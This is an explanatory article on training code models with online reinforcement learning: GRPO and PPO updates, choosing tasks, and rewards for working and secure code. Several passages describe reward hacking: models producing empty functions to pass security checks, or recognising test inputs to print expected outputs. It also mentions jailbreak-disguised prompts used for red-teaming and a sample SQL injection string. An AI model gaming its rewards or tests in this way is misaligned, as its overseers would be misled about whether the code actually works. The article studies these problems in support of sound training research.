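# Training code models by online reinforcement learning: reward models, and rewards that keep the code working

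## What is trained, and how a reward changes it

Reinforcement learning for code trains a language model to write better programs. The model writes many programs, an automatic procedure gives each one a score, called a reward, and the training software adjusts the model so that programs like the high-scoring ones become more likely. This usually happens late in training, when the model can already program passably because it has learned to predict existing code and follow instructions.

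At first, the reward was based on running each program against tests to check whether it worked. More recent work also rewards code for being secure, meaning free of vulnerabilities that an attacker could exploit. These aims can conflict, since a program that does nothing has no vulnerabilities but is useless. Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) found in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* that earlier security training often left models writing code that no longer worked.

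### One training step

A code model writes a program one token (a word fragment or symbol) at a time. Given the task and the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random with those probabilities. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in a program gives the probability of the whole program. In reinforcement learning, the resulting distribution over programs is called a policy, written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $y$ is the program, $x$ is the task, and $\theta$ is the model's weights. Training changes only the weights. The reward is a single number, with no information about which line was at fault.

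Because the draw is random, the same task yields different programs on different attempts, and training depends on those differences. One step runs like this:

1. Take a batch of tasks and sample several programs for each from the current policy. Each sampled program is a rollout.
2. Score every program, for instance with unit tests, which run the code on a chosen input and compare the result with the expected one.
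3. Compare each program's score with the scores of the others for the same task. The result is the program's advantage, positive if it did better than the comparison level and negative if it did worse.
4. Adjust the weights so that the tokens of programs with a positive advantage become more probable and those of programs with a negative advantage less so.

The next step samples from the adjusted model, which writes slightly different programs, and scores those. This is what makes the training online.

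### From scores to advantages

The usual recipe for the third step is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training models to solve mathematics problems, introduced. For a group of $G$ programs with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of program $i$ is its reward minus the group's mean $\bar r$, divided by the group's standard deviation $\sigma_r$:

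$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

Suppose the model writes four programs for a task, two pass the tests and two fail, and the rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0. The mean is 0.5, so the differences from it are +0.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. Each squares to 0.25, the average of the squares is 0.25, and its root, the standard deviation, is 0.5. The advantages are therefore +1, +1, −1, −1. (Software that divides the squares by $G-1$ instead of $G$ gets ±0.87, which changes the size of the push and leaves its direction alone.)

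With rewards 1, 0, 0, 0, the single success gets +1.73 and each failure −0.58, so a success is reinforced more strongly when it is rare. If all four programs get the same reward, every difference is zero and the task contributes nothing to the reward-driven part of the update. *RePO* (2025) notes that this happens most often on tasks that are far too easy or far too hard. Equal rewards would also make the formula divide zero by zero, so *MedLoc-R1* (2026), an application of GRPO to medical images, includes a small constant under the square root.

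Each advantage depends on how a program's reward compares with the others in its group. Rewards of 10, 10, 0, 0 therefore give the same advantages as 1, 1, 0, 0, and if the score allows partial credit, the best of four broken programs still gets a positive advantage.

In the simplest version, every token is given the advantage of its whole program. If a program fails because of one wrong character, training makes all its tokens less likely, including the sensible ones, and relies on those tokens also appearing in programs that pass. *DeepSeekMath* also tested scoring each step of a solution separately, which did better than a single score at the end. GRPO averages over the tokens within each program before it averages over programs, so a token in a 50-token program carries ten times the weight of one in a 500-token program. *DAPO* (2025) notes that this may affect performance.

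### Keeping the updates small

Sampling programs takes a lot of compute, and reusing one batch for several updates reduces the number of samples needed. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, observed that doing this naively often changes the policy so much that its performance collapses. They limit the change by clipping, a method GRPO also uses. For each token, the software computes the ratio of its new probability to its probability when the program was sampled. Once training has pushed that ratio outside a band around 1, typically 0.8 to 1.2, pushing it further in the same direction no longer improves the training objective.

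If a token had probability 0.10 and belongs to a program with a positive advantage, the objective stops rewarding increases once the probability reaches 0.12, a ratio of 1.2. With a negative advantage, it stops rewarding decreases at 0.08. The limit applies only to changes in the direction the advantage favors. If an update makes a token with a positive advantage less likely, the objective still counts the full loss, so the next update can correct this. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best run gets 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with this limit and −0.39 with no limit.

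The effect of clipping depends on how many updates the model gets from each batch of samples. In the main run of *DeepSeekMath*, the model received a single update after each round of sampling, so the ratio was exactly 1 and the clip never acted. Wu and colleagues split each batch of 256 into two halves, so clipping could affect only the second half.

Clipping looks back one round, and a thousand small steps in the same direction still add up. A second brake therefore measures the distance from the starting model, by means of the KL divergence between the two models' output distributions. GRPO estimates it for each token as

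$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the token's probability under the starting model and $\pi_\theta$ its probability now. The expression is zero when the two agree. For a token that has become twice as likely it is $0.5 + 0.69 - 1$, or about 0.19. The software multiplies it by a coefficient, 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*, and subtracts it from the objective.

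That is a light penalty beside advantages of ±1. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (Le, Jang and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a security-checking system called FALCON, uses an even smaller coefficient, 0.001, but subtracts the penalty from the reward instead of the objective, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. Both penalties are meant to keep the model close to its starting point, because a model that drifts far from it can produce programs for which the reward is no longer a good guide, a problem known as over-optimisation.

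Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), introduced by Schulman and his co-authors, uses the same clipped update as GRPO but gets its comparison level from a second network, the value function. This network is trained to predict how much reward the policy can expect from a half-written program, and the advantage measures how far the outcome exceeds that prediction. For language models, the value function is typically about as large as the policy. It is also hard to train because the reward usually arrives only at the last token, while the prediction has to be right at every token. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves memory but requires sampling several new programs for every task.

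The method predates GRPO. *CodeRL* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gave a program −1 if it did not compile, −0.6 if it crashed, −0.3 if it failed any test and +1 if it passed them all. It compared each sampled program with the one the model produces by always taking its most probable token. A second network, the critic, weighted individual tokens, since one stray space can break a Python program. The 770-million-parameter model solved 2.69% of the problems in APPS, a collection of programming exercises, at the first attempt, compared with 1.82% for a model about eight times its size that was fine-tuned on the same collection in the ordinary way. RLTF (Reinforcement Learning from Unit Test Feedback) followed in 2023. Later systems, such as DeepSeek-R1 and DeepCoder (both 2025), kept the tests, mostly dropped the critic, and moved to larger models that reason at length before they answer. FALCON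 and SecCoderX (Wu and co-authors) both train with GRPO.

### Online training against fixed examples

Supervised fine-tuning and preference training take less compute than online reinforcement learning, and both learn from a dataset prepared in advance. Supervised fine-tuning shows the model a task with a good program and raises the probability of that program, token by token. Preference training, whose best-known form is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), uses pairs, such as a vulnerable program and its repaired version, and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse.

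Neither method scores what the model writes during training. If the model often makes a mistake that appears nowhere in the dataset, no example corrects it. Fine-tuning also rewards resemblance to one particular solution, which is a poor measure for code because a correct program can look nothing like the reference and a near copy can fail to run. Online training penalises the model's own errors and rewards any program that scores well, including one that no human wrote.

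The clearest evidence that online sampling helps comes from mathematics. *DeepSeekMath* compares two runs that fine-tune a small model on correct sampled solutions. In the first run, the solutions came from the starting model. In the second, online run, they came from the model as it stood at that point in training. The two runs performed about equally well early on, when the model had changed little, but the online run was clearly better later. GRPO, which makes bad solutions less likely as well as good ones more likely, did better still.

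The same paper also found that after reinforcement learning, the model's majority answer over many attempts was right more often, but the share of problems it solved at least once in those attempts did not rise. Training had made the model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. The researchers suspected that their plain sampling method and narrow choice of questions caused this limit, so it may not be general.

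For security, training may mostly need to make the model more reliable. Wu and colleagues argue that code models already hold the knowledge needed to write secure code and that a suitable reward brings it out. They infer this from the improved scores in their experiments and did not test it separately. It is consistent with how GRPO works, since a secure solution can earn a reward only if the model samples it.

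Online training takes more computation than training on a fixed dataset, because the model has to write every program during training and each program then has to be scored. Le and colleagues trained on 655 tasks with eight programs per task and went through the tasks 50 times. One training run of a model with 3 or 7 billion parameters therefore generated about 262,000 programs and used eight A100 graphics processors. Wu and colleagues used 24,000 tasks, ten programs per task and five passes, which makes up to 1.2 million programs. A second model with 8 billion parameters had to evaluate them.

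### A program that works and is not secure

Here is a short Python function that looks up a user by name in a database.

```python
def find_user(db, name):
    query = "SELECT id, name FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
    return db.execute(query).fetchall()
```

Two unit tests might check that the function finds "alice", who is in the database, and returns an empty list for "nobody", who is not. The function passes both. But if a visitor types `' OR '1'='1` as the name, the database receives a query for rows where the name is empty or 1 equals 1. The second condition is always true, so the function returns every user in the table. This is an SQL injection, in which text that should have been data becomes part of the command. Sending the name separately, with `db.execute("SELECT id, name FROM users WHERE name = ?", (name,))`, prevents this because the database never treats the name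 as a command.

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public list maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, gives each type of software weakness a number. For example, SQL injection is CWE-89. Researchers use these numbers to say which weaknesses a training set or benchmark covers.

Ordinary tests miss the flaw because they use ordinary names. A test with the name O'Brien would expose it, since the apostrophe breaks the query, but the test author may not think of it. An automatic security score therefore has to come from something other than ordinary tests. One source is a static analyser, which reads the source code without running it and applies fixed rules, such as a warning whenever a program builds a query by joining strings. Another is a reward model, a trained model whose judgement serves as the reward. The one in SecCoderX receives a program and the CWE type to look for, writes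 an analysis and ends with a verdict of vulnerable or not. A third is to run an attack, such as the visitor's input above, and watch what the program does.

Now consider a different answer to the same task:

```python
def find_user(db, name):
    return []
```

Code that sends no query gives an attacker nothing to inject into. Wu and colleagues note that "empty code would always be 'safe'" according to a security check.

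| Version | Finds "alice" | Returns nothing for "nobody" | Resists injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query built from strings | yes | yes | no |
| Empty function | no | yes | yes |
| Name sent separately | yes | yes | yes |

Much of the code that current models write fits the first row. Le and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in OpenCode, a program that lets a model edit whole code repositories, on 186 Python tasks from a security benchmark. Its changes met the functional criteria on 93.01% of the tasks and the security criteria on 28.49%.

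A reward for security alone would push such a model towards the second row. If the four sampled programs are two empty functions and two working functions with the injection flaw, a perfectly accurate security check gives them 1, 1, 0, 0, and the advantages are again +1, +1, −1, −1. The update makes the empty functions more likely and the working ones less likely. Researchers call this reward hacking because the model earns reward through a gap in the scoring, even though the security check made no mistake.

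## Choosing the programming tasks and sampling the programs

A task can train a model to write secure code only if the model sometimes writes vulnerable code for it and sometimes writes secure code. If every rollout in a group is secure, or every one is vulnerable, a security check gives them all the same reward, and the model learns nothing about security from the group. Most everyday requests are unsuitable because they rarely lead to vulnerable code. For example, a function that sorts a list of numbers offers little opportunity for an injection flaw. Researchers therefore construct tasks in which a particular weakness is likely.

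### How often a group teaches nothing

Suppose a program earns 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and each rollout succeeds independently with probability $p$. The chance that all $G$ rollouts in a group get the same reward is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

*Where Groups Split* (2026), a paper on selecting tasks for GRPO, treats this as the quantity that decides whether a task is worth sampling. With ten rollouts, the number Wu and colleagues use, it comes to:

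| Success rate | All ten fail | All ten succeed | No advantage for any program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90.4% | almost never | 90.4% |
| 10% | 34.9% | almost never | 34.9% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

The formula is symmetrical, so a task with a 90% success rate wastes as many groups as one with a 10% success rate. When the success rate is close to 0% or 100%, sampling more programs per task reduces the waste only slowly. At a success rate of 1%, it takes 69 programs to have an even chance of at least one success. For a security reward, success means a secure program, so a task can be easy to program and still have a 1% success rate.

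In practice, the reward often has other parts. Wu and colleagues also score length and formatting, so ten equally vulnerable programs can still earn different rewards. The update then pushes the model towards the preferred length without changing how secure its code is.

### Turning known vulnerabilities into tasks

Vulnerability-detection datasets hold thousands of real mistakes, mostly code from public repositories before and after a security fix, labelled with the CWE type. They do not contain the request that would lead a programmer to write such code. Wu and colleagues use a language model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, to fill that gap for SecCoderX:

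1. They take a vulnerable snippet and its CWE type from PrimeVul or R2Vul, two datasets they chose for their accurate labels.
2. The language model proposes several kinds of software repository in which a developer might write similar code. It proposes ten for CWE types with fewer than 1,000 vulnerable samples and five for the rest, which gives rare weaknesses more coverage.
3. From these proposals they draw up to 1,000 per CWE type and pair each with a random language out of C, C++, Java, JavaScript and Python.
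4. The language model writes a coding task set in that repository and likely to lead to the weakness. Its instructions forbid it to ask for unsafe code or to hint at the weakness, and the task must fit in 300 lines. If the weakness cannot occur in the chosen language, the model picks another language.

The second step relies on the observation that the same flaw occurs in quite different software. For example, a database query built from strings, like the one in `find_user`, could appear in a login service, an administration page or a reporting module.

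Wu and colleagues show one example from start to finish. The seed is a C function that reads a directory setting from a configuration file. Its weakness is CWE-59, link following, in which a program opens a file without checking whether the name is a symbolic link, which redirects to another place on the disk. The language model proposed a tool that builds and tests software automatically, a deployment tool, and a music program that loads plug-ins. The resulting tasks were in Python, Java and JavaScript.

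The Python task is to write a function that creates a folder inside a workspace, rejects any path leading outside it, and writes a log file in the new folder. A program that checks only the text of the path will accept `build/output` even if `build` is a link to a folder outside the workspace, and will then write the log file there. It is less clear what a vulnerable answer to the JavaScript task would look like, because that function only takes a list of paths and returns those that are existing directories.

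The result is about 24,000 tasks covering 24 CWE types. Each task keeps its CWE label, which later specifies the weakness the reward model should check for. Before training a model, Wu and colleagues have it write a reference program for every task. They then discard the tasks whose reference program has fewer than five lines. Their pipeline does not measure how often the model's programs contain the intended weakness, so for some tasks the model may write ten secure programs every time.

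For training, they sample the ten programs at a temperature of 0.8. Temperature controls how strongly the sampling favours probable tokens. At 1, the software draws tokens with the model's own probabilities, and at 0 it always takes the most probable token, as it does for the reference program. For a temperature $T$ in between, it raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales them to sum to 1. At 0.8, a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 80% and 20% becomes 85% and 15%. A lower temperature makes the rollouts more alike, so more groups have equal rewards, while a higher one selects improbable tokens more often, which can break a program.

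Each task gets 50 rollouts over the five passes of training. If the success rate on a task stays at 1%, there is a 61% chance that none of the 50 succeeds.

### Requests that ask for the vulnerability

Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025), in *PurpCode*, also start from vulnerable code, but they first check that it is vulnerable. They collected 91,974 snippets from a public vulnerability database, existing datasets, and a language model they asked to break particular security rules. They kept the 7,288 in which CodeGuru, Amazon's static analyser, confirmed a vulnerability. These snippets are all in Python and cover 90 CWE types. CodeGuru confirmed a vulnerability in only 3% of the roughly 58,000 snippets that a model had translated into Python from languages such as C and C++. The translation may have removed some flaws, and CodeGuru, which has only 131 detectors for Python, may have missed others.

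A language model used the confirmed snippets to write about 69,000 prompts of three kinds. About 26,000 are requests for code similar to the snippet. Another 21,000 contain harmless code whose natural continuation is vulnerable, such as the first lines of a function that builds a file path. The other 21,000 are requests to edit code that is already vulnerable, for instance by adding another flaw. Liu and colleagues then disguised the intent of some prompts with jailbreaks, wordings designed to get past a model's refusals, and used 11,000 of these single-message attacks on code security. To avoid training on the test material, they excluded seed code that came from four security benchmarks and checked the finished prompts for overlap with the benchmarks' test sets.

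They describe this as red-teaming, or attacking one's own system to find its failures. The tasks in SecCoderX imitate a developer who has not thought about security, whereas many of those in PurpCode imitate a user who wants insecure code. Some explicitly require the program to run a shell command through `os.system`, a Python function that is open to command injection. A secure program cannot always satisfy such a request, so refusing may be the best response, and the PurpCode reward gives refusals partial credit. Wu and colleagues avoid the problem by banning such requests when they generate the tasks. This suits a model meant to help ordinary developers, but the model gets no practice with users who insist on an unsafe method. The two systems also differ in their rewards and starting models, so their final scores do not show which set of tasks works better.

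### Choosing the difficulty

Tasks that are too hard can stall training. Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Execution*, trained a diffusion model, which fills in a masked program over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. With ten rollouts per task, the reward from running tests stayed near zero throughout training. *DRIVE* (2025), a study of competitive programming, grouped 175 problems by the model's accuracy over eight rollouts before training. Accuracy rose fastest on medium-difficulty problems and barely changed on the hardest.

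*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that very easy tasks dominate the early updates while the model's outputs become less varied, so the model explores less when it reaches harder problems later. Raising the number of real coding problems from 25,000 to 81,000 did not solve this, and an 8-billion-parameter model still stopped improving early.

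One remedy is to sample first and discard afterwards. *DAPO* introduced dynamic sampling, which draws extra tasks, drops those whose rollouts all earn the same reward, and continues until the batch is full. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains models to write database queries, draws 12 candidate tasks for every place in the batch and samples 16 answers to each, or 192 answers per place. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) criticizes this approach for generating full rollouts and then discarding them, and instead predicts each task's success rate beforehand.

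Liu and colleagues reduced the waste differently, by using the fraction of the last batch that had mixed rewards to size the next one. If they want 64 useful tasks and half of the last batch was useful, they draw 128, and they train on every useful task they get. In their comparison, this took 611 seconds per update, against 694 for the *DAPO* method, which also discarded 15% of the useful tasks because it had collected more than it needed. The resulting model scored higher on seven of eight benchmarks.

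Filtering does not always improve results. In *Cost-Aware Learning* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 71.2 over four benchmarks with plain GRPO and 70.6 with GRPO plus this filtering. A plausible reason for the small gap is that groups with equal rewards do not push the model in a wrong direction, so removing them mainly makes each update less noisy, while requiring more sampling. *ReNCE* (2026), which trains reasoning models with a different objective from GRPO, improved results with a stricter rule that keeps a task only if at least half its rollouts fail.

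Filtering the tasks once, before training, takes less computation than filtering them during training. *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026) cut a collection of 89,000 coding problems to 11,937 by removing those that another model always passed or always failed. This assumes that the same problems are hard for that model and the one being trained. Liu and colleagues used their own model to filter, excluding prompts from an earlier training stage that it had passed more than 70% of the time.

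However, a pass rate from a handful of attempts is a rough measure. With eight attempts, "more than 70%" means at least six passes, and a task with a true pass rate of 60% gets that many by luck 32% of the time. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) examined how stable difficulty labels based on pass rates are, using mathematics problems and a model with half a billion parameters. They labelled problems as hard based on 8 to 16 attempts each, then repeated the procedure. Of the problems labelled hard in either round, only 63% to 73% were labelled hard in both, and they estimated that 90% agreement would take 242 attempts per problem. Given 128 further attempts at each of 218 problems that had earned no reward in training, the model solved 116 of them at least once. A filter that permanently removes every task with no early success would therefore lose many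 that the model can solve. Re-estimating the pass rate during training makes such errors less harmful.

Another approach is a curriculum, an order of training that usually runs from easy to hard. Sancaktar and colleagues point out that in real collections the hard problems often do not build on the easy ones, so they generated related versions of the same problem. A single language model serves as both teacher and student. The teacher, set to reason at length, writes a problem, and the student, set to reason only briefly, attempts it 32 times. Over six rounds, the teacher makes the problem harder if the student's pass rate is above 65% and easier if it is zero. The pass rate on one problem, about counting dice combinations, fell from 87.5% to 25% after the teacher added a limit on the number of dice.

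Adding 20,000 such problems to 25,000 real ones improved coding performance on all three models, with the same total amount of training. This mix also beat training on the 81,000 real problems on most of the coding measures. Problems inspired by random open-source code did better than those inspired by solutions to the real problems, even at matched difficulty, which suggests that variety contributed to the gains along with graded difficulty.

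Ouyang and colleagues kept the hard tasks and made them easier during training by revealing parts of the correct solution. With rewards from tests, revealing a random quarter of the solution's tokens raised accuracy on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, from 53.9% to 68.1%. Revealing half gave only 54.5%, perhaps because it left the model too little to work out. For security tasks, this method needs a secure reference solution, which the tasks in SecCoderX do not have.

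Except for Liu and colleagues' work, all this evidence comes from rewarding correct programs or mathematical answers. The arithmetic of equal rewards also applies to security rewards, but the best thresholds may differ.

### Flawed and impossible tasks

An impossible task usually just wastes computation, because all ten programs fail and their equal rewards give each of them zero advantage. It does harm when one program passes without solving the task, for instance by recognising the test input and printing the expected output. The rewards are then a single 1 and nine 0s, with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3, so the passing program's advantage is $0.9/0.3 = +3$. That is the largest advantage a group of ten can give, and three times what each success gets in an evenly split group. Since the task has no correct solution, every reward it gives reinforces cheating.

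Incorrect tests harm training even when the model doesn't cheat. Suppose someone writes tests for `find_user` by recording what the vulnerable version does. That version raises a database error for the name O'Brien, so the test requires an error. The secure version finds the user, so it fails the test and gets a negative advantage. Tests can also be too lenient, which rewards broken programs.

A practical way to check automatically generated tests is to run them on both verified-correct and known-wrong solutions, as *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) does. It removes tests that cause timeouts or errors, then drops problems whose remaining tests do not give a usable signal of correctness. Some problems drop out earlier because the generator produced no usable tests for them, which may skew the remaining collection towards problems with simpler inputs.

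Filtering by pass rate cannot replace this check. It removes impossible tasks that the model never passes, but if the model passes one by cheating in four attempts out of ten, the task looks like an ideal training example. The tasks in SecCoderX come with neither tests nor known solutions, so Wu and colleagues cannot screen them this way. Their five-line minimum catches only tasks for which the model wrote almost nothing.

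## Rewarding code that works

A correctness reward has to separate working programs from broken ones across hundreds of thousands of rollouts that nobody reads. The usual method is to run tests, but on hard tasks every program may fail, and wrong programs can pass weak tests. Many tasks, including the 24,000 in SecCoderX, have no tests. Researchers have developed several other rewards for these cases, each with its own drawbacks and errors.

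| Reward | What it needs | Main cost | Typical error | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified unit tests | Tests checked against a correct solution | Running every program in isolation | Accepts bugs that no test covers | Tasks the model sometimes solves |
| Partial credit | A record of how far each program got | Little beyond running it | Pays for programs that do not solve the task | Tasks the model almost never solves |
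| Static checker | A tool such as Pylint | Very low | Has no information about the task | Hard tasks, as a supplement to tests |
| Model-written tests | A model trained to write tests | Writing and running them | Wrong expected outputs | Tasks with few or no tests |
| Learned reward model | Many programs labelled as passing or failing | Running a second large model | High scores for plausible wrong code | Tasks without tests, or alongside tests |
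| Process reward | A way to score intermediate steps | Extra analysis of each program | Good scores for steps that lead nowhere | Telling passing programs apart |

### Passing all the tests or some of them

With an all-or-nothing reward, a program earns 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise. The other common choice is the share of tests passed, so a program that passes seven tests out of ten earns 0.7. Failed programs can then receive different scores, so fewer groups end up with equal rewards.

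Rewarding the share of tests passed can also reward the wrong thing. The empty version of `find_user` passes one of its two tests, the one for "nobody", and earns 0.5. Suppose a group contains two empty functions and two functions that crash. With an all-or-nothing reward, all four get 0 and the model learns nothing. With the share of tests passed, the rewards are 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, which give advantages of +1, +1, −1, −1, and training makes the empty function more likely.

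One working function in the group changes this. If the other three are empty, the shares of tests passed are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, and each empty function gets an advantage of −0.58, the same as with all-or-nothing scoring. Rewarding the share of tests passed is therefore riskiest on tasks where the model never finds a complete solution, which are also the tasks where an all-or-nothing reward gives no signal.

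### Partial credit for programs that fail

Writing valid code is much easier than writing code that works. *SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026) tested a 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on contest problems, in which a program reads input and must print exactly the right answer. The model wrote valid Python on 83.4% of the problems and passed all the tests on 14.3%. Across the models tested, about 60% of the failures printed a wrong answer and about 25% printed nothing. A typical program that prints nothing reads a number and doubles it, but lacks the line to print the result. It fails the test and scores zero, the same as text that is not valid Python.

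Sijwali and Saha therefore pay for each stage a program reaches:

| Stage reached | Functional reward |
|---|---|
| Not valid Python | 0 |
| Valid Python | 0.2 |
| Runs without an error | 0.4 |
| Prints something | 0.6 |
| Passes $k$ of $T$ tests | $0.6 + 0.4 \cdot k/T$ |

The silent program now gets a reward of 0.4, and adding the missing line raises it. CodeRL used a similar scale in 2022, but it gave −0.3 to every program that ran and failed a test.

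The newer scale's weakness is that it gives too much reward before a program passes any tests. A program that ignores its input and prints 0 scores 0.6, and passing the first of ten tests adds only 0.04. In a group where no program passes a test, any program that prints text gets the highest available score. The model may then learn to write programs that reliably print something, because more ambitious attempts sometimes crash.

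The experiment was too small to show whether this happens. Sijwali and Saha fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on example solutions, continued with PPO, and evaluated each version on 20 problems. After the longest PPO run, the number of valid programs had risen from 9 (45%) to 12 (60%), and the number that passed at least one test had risen from zero to one (5%). A model that passes at least one test on 5% of problems on average would still pass none on a set of 20 about 36% of the time, so the rise from zero to one is compatible with no improvement.

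Two other PPO runs did worse than the starting model, with 15% and 25% valid programs. The study also had no run with an all-or-nothing reward for comparison, so even a larger gain could have come from the extra training. The reported average reward looks too low. The full reward is 0.6 times the functional score plus up to 0.4 for security, and every program got the full 0.4. If 45% of the programs were valid, the average should have been at least 0.45, but it was reported as 0.40. The evaluation probably scored programs only by the share of tests they passed. Sijwali and Saha call the study a pilot and list a larger evaluation and the missing comparisons as next steps.

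### Scoring code with a checker

Another way to get a signal on hard tasks is to score the code without running it. Ouyang and colleagues compared five rewards by training two 7-billion-parameter diffusion models, DiffuCoder and Dream-Coder, with each reward alone. One reward came from running tests. Another came from Pylint, which checks Python code for poor style and likely errors, such as undefined names and unreachable lines. Pylint scores each program from 0 to 10, and the reward is that score divided by 10. The other three rewarded code that the software could extract from the model's answer, code that parsed, and similarity to a reference program.

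The table gives the accuracy after training on HumanEval and on LiveCodeBench, a harder collection of contest problems.

| Sole reward | DiffuCoder, HumanEval | DiffuCoder, LiveCodeBench | Dream-Coder, HumanEval | Dream-Coder, LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running tests | 53.9 | 14.9 | 69.1 | 3.6 |
| Extractable code | 65.2 | 14.0 | 68.3 | 8.1 |
| Code that parses | 52.0 | 7.3 | 67.5 | 7.7 |
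| Pylint score | 67.1 | 15.5 | 70.9 | 4.0 |
| Similarity | 65.7 | 13.8 | 70.3 | 7.5 |

DiffuCoder scored higher on both benchmarks when the reward came from Pylint instead of tests. It also scored higher on a third benchmark, MBPP, with 61.7 against 60.8. Using Pylint shortened each rollout from 29.3 to 26.5 seconds because no tests had to run. A style checker can do better than tests here because these runs used the hardest of three sets of training tasks, and programs that all fail the tests still get different Pylint scores.

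However, rewarding the model merely for producing extractable code gave a HumanEval score of 65.2, 11.3 points higher than rewarding it with tests. Pylint's advantage over tests was 13.2 points. Since the reward for extractable code does not measure the code's quality, much of Pylint's advantage may come from a problem in the run with tests, or from training the model to present its answers in the expected form. The comparison does not include a score for the model before reinforcement learning, which would help to distinguish these explanations.

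The results for Dream-Coder are mixed. The Pylint reward raised the HumanEval score by 1.8 points, made almost no difference on MBPP, and scored about half as much on LiveCodeBench as the reward for extractable code. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the 0.6-point difference in DiffuCoder's LiveCodeBench score may be noise. The scoring was also unusually strict, counting a problem as solved only if three separate samples all passed, which favors training that makes a model consistent. A language model wrote the tests used as the reward, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the tests vary in quality. The study supports using Pylint in place of tests when the tests give almost no signal, but it did not compare Pylint with good tests on tasks of suitable difficulty.

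A Pylint score also doesn't depend on the task, so a tidy program that sorts a list can score well even when the request was for a database query. When the researchers combined Pylint and similar scores with the test reward, most of the rise in total reward came from the scores that were easier to raise, which is a problem of how to weight them.

### What weak tests reward

Tests that are too few or too easy let buggy code earn the reward. Both tests for `find_user` use lower-case names, so a function that converts every name it is given to lower case before searching would pass, but it would fail to find a user stored as "Alice". If only two functions in a group of ten pass, one correct and one with this bug, both earn 1 and get an advantage of +2. The update then reinforces the buggy function as strongly as the correct one, even though the model did not cheat.

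Tests can also be too strict. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) point out in *SWE-RM* that tests from real software projects are often overly specific, for instance because they accept only the original developer's fix. Some are unrelated to the problem the model is meant to solve.

*CodeScaler* gives an idea of how much test quality matters. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on different collections of problems, rewarding it only when its code passed every test. With DeepCoder's 24,000 problems, whose tests are verified and come mostly from programming contests, the model averaged 37.01 over four benchmarks. With KodCode, a larger collection whose tests a language model wrote, it averaged 33.54. The problems also differ, so the tests may not explain the whole gap. Zhu and colleagues emphasise that KodCode's artificial problems have no trusted solution,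 which makes it hard to write tests for unusual cases.

### Tests written by a model

Model-written tests are attractive because they can provide rewards for any task that has a description. A test consists of an input and the output a correct program should give. Writing one can be easier than solving the task, because the model can choose an input small enough to work out the output without writing a program. But the expected output may be wrong, and then the test fails every correct program.

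Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when a set of imperfect tests still favors correct programs. Let $p$ be the share of generated tests that are correct, $a$ the chance that a wrong program passes a correct test, and $b$ the chance that a wrong program passes an incorrect one. A correct program passes every correct test and fails every incorrect one, so it passes a random test with probability $p$. A wrong program passes with probability $pa + (1-p)b$. The average advantage of the correct program, per test, is the difference:

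$$\mu = p(1-a) - (1-p)b$$

If 80% of the tests are correct, and wrong programs pass 40% of the correct tests and 10% of the incorrect ones, then $\mu = 0.8 \times 0.6 - 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.46$. Adding tests then makes the correct program more likely to have the higher total. If only 20% of the tests are correct, and wrong programs pass 70% of those and 20% of the others, $\mu$ is −0.10, and adding similar tests makes the wrong program more likely to have the higher total. Problems with yes-or-no answers are especially risky, because a test that expects the wrong answer passes exactly the programs that give it.

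The formula also shows why a tester should not be rewarded simply for writing correct tests, since that would encourage trivial tests that wrong programs also pass. Wang and colleagues used a method called CURE to train one model to write both programs and tests. For each task, the model writes 16 programs and 16 tests, and the software runs every program against all the generated tests and a set of trusted tests. A program earns more for each trusted test it passes. If all the correct programs pass a generated test, the test earns one point for every wrong program that fails it. If any correct program fails the test, it loses one point for every wrong program that passes it.

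In a shorter comparison, this reward lowered $a$ to 36.5% and $b$ to 9.1%, against 42.2% and 14.7% with a reward that gave a test 1 whenever every correct program passed it. If half the tests were correct in both cases, $\mu$ would be 0.27 and 0.22, respectively. After full training, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter ReasonFlux-Coder models wrote correct tests 37.8 percentage points more often on average than the models they started from, and their accuracy at writing programs rose by 5.3 points.

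The researchers then trained a 14-billion-parameter model for 150 steps, using tests written by a separate 4-billion-parameter ReasonFlux-Coder as the reward. They say it improved about as much as a second copy trained on trusted tests. This is the most direct evidence that generated tests can replace human-made ones in the reward. But it covers only one trained model, and the tester had learned from trusted tests, so the method reduces the need for them without removing it. On CodeForces, a collection of contest problems, only 65.8% of the tester's tests were correct, so a correct program would fail about one test in three. An all-or-nothing score would then reject almost every correct program, but the number of tests passed can still rank programs usefully.

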